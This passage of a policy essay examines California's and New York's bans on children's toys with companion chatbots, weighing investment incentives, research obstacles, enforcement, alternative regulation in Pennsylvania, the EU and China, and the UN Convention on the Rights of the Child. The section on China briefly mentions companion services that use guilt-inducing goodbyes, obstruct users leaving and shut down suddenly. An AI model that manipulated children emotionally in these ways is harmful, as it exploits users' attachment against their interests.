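In its testimony, *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation called the ban overly broad and argued that it would discourage investment and deny children technology that might benefit them. Some benefit is plausible, since autistic children who kept their Qrobot for eight weeks became less anxious, although they did worse with people than children whose robot was put away. Neither ban exempts toys that support therapy, though a device used only for treatment might not count as a toy.

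The argument that the bans discourage investment in safer toys is more convincing. A company that spent two years making its toy bear safe could not sell it as a companion in either state until the bans expired, so it has less reason to try. It could still sell the bear elsewhere. Lawmakers could have kept the incentive by exempting toys that pass an independent safety test.

The Civil Justice Association of California, which opposed the bill, feared that a vague definition of "toy" would lead to lawsuits over products nobody considers toys. Lawmakers later limited the ban to physical products and lowered the age, but also extended it to products that are only marketed for play. The bill still passed California's Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 to 1, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla.

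ConsumerAffairs reports that the Toy Association opposes moratoriums, prefers to study whether the products are safe, and has written guidelines for makers of AI toys. Voluntary guidelines will do little about companies that ignore them, but the association is right that someone needs to study the toys. Padilla, who wrote California's bill, said it "hits the pause button" so that lawmakers can get the protections right. Gounardes also wanted a pause so that experts could study the effects on children.

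New York's final law does not provide for such a study. The first version of the bill, also published by the New York State Senate, included an "Interagency study" section. According to LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S09408* (2026), the study would have covered the toys' educational value, their risks to child development and whether parental controls work, with results due within four years. The amended bill dropped the section, although Gounardes' office still described a task force when the Senate passed the bill in June. California's law does not provide for a study either, so lawmakers may know little more when the bans expire than they did when they passed them.

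The New York ban could get in the way of research. In a randomised trial, researchers would give the toy to half of a group of willing families, and New York forbids anyone to "distribute" one. The attorney general might have no power over a university that doesn't operate the chatbot, but the university's lawyers would probably still worry. A trial would be easier in California, which prohibits making, selling and exchanging the toys but doesn't mention giving them away.

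Researchers might instead compare children in the two states with children elsewhere, but the effect of a ban would be hard to detect. If a toy raised a child's vocabulary score by a quarter of a standard deviation, and 15% of families would own one without a ban, then removing every toy would lower the average score by less than 0.04 of a standard deviation. Researchers would need about 11,000 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this, compared with about 250 in each group of a trial. They would also have to rule out every other difference between, say, New York and Ohio as the cause.

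### Toys ordered from abroad

A parent in Brooklyn can still order a talking bear from a foreign website. New York's ban covers sales "in this state", and the attorney general could argue that this includes deliveries to Brooklyn, but collecting a fine from a small company in Shenzhen would be difficult. Sellers with no reputation to protect are the most likely to evade the ban.

Large online marketplaces can do much more to stop these sales. Amazon requires its sellers to obey the law, so once the bans are in force, its policy should rule out selling companion toys to customers in both states. It began removing many AI toys before either ban applied. If Amazon finds one national rule simpler than separate state rules, the bans could also affect families in states that have not passed one.

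Sellers may also try to avoid the bans by labelling toys for small children as for older teenagers, as some online listings already did. This should not work in California, where the ban applies if a product is marketed for younger children. New York uses the federal definition, which also depends on a product's advertising and how consumers commonly see it. The maker's label counts only if it is reasonable.

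### Other ways to regulate the toys

Other proposals take different approaches. One in Pennsylvania would apply to toys that can hold a conversation, whether or not they simulate a relationship. That would close the gap for toys that chat but don't remember earlier conversations, and makers could not avoid the law by removing questions about feelings. It would also cover a toy that only discusses dinosaurs, which a child is unlikely to see as a best friend. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reports that a Maryland bill to regulate the toys without banning them failed. In Congress, Senators Tammy Duckworth, a Democrat, and Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, have proposed a bill to study the toys, which could provide some of the evidence that the state laws do not.

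The European Union will let companies sell AI toys but make them assess the risks first. Its new Toy Safety Regulation applies from August 2030 to toys for children under 14. Manufacturers of digital toys will have to consider any relevant risks to children's mental health, as well as dangers from chemicals and small parts. Unlike the American bans, this system could reward a company for improving its bear, provided that somebody checks the company's assessment. The safety labels that the Cambridge researchers want would also fit into it. California's ban expires five months after the regulation starts to apply, which is too soon for lawmakers there to learn much from Europe. New York's ban lasts about a year longer.

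China regulates the service that the toy provides. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. In a draft published in December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a special mode for minors, with time limits and reminders that the companion is not real. Services would need a guardian's consent before offering a minor emotional companionship, and guardians could see summaries of use and block particular characters. Companies would also have to let users leave without obstruction and give notice before withdrawing a service. These two provisions directly address guilt-inducing goodbyes and sudden shutdowns, which neither American ban does. But most of the draft's protections for minors depend on a company knowing that the user is a child and on a parent paying attention.

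### Machine care and the rights of the child

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, predates all these machines. The United States has signed but never ratified it, so it does not bind California or New York. It is still a useful test because almost every other country has accepted it.

The Convention makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in all actions concerning children. It gives children a right to be cared for by their parents as far as possible, and gives parents the main responsibility for raising them. These provisions count against a machine that takes the place of a child's parents for most of the day, though they don't forbid an hour with a talking bear while her father cooks. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the Convention similarly advised that digital devices in general should not replace personal contact between children and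 their parents or carers.

The Convention also requires governments to help parents and to take steps to ensure that the children of working parents can use childcare services for which they are eligible. A ban on toys does not help a mother who bought a robot because she couldn't find a childminder. Childcare institutions must also meet official standards, including for the number and suitability of their staff. Sharkey and Sharkey feared that nurseries or orphanages might buy robots to make up for a shortage of carers, but an institution that did so would have trouble meeting those standards.

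Children also have rights to privacy and play, and to have their views taken seriously in matters that affect them, in line with their age and maturity. A toy that passes a child's secrets to several companies conflicts with the right to privacy, whether or not it counts as a companion. Under the Convention, adults should give children more say as they grow, though this does not mean letting a three-year-old decide what is safe. Separate rules for toddlers, schoolchildren and teenagers would fit this principle better than a single cut-off at 12 or 16, and lawmakers could ask older children for their views before the bans expire.
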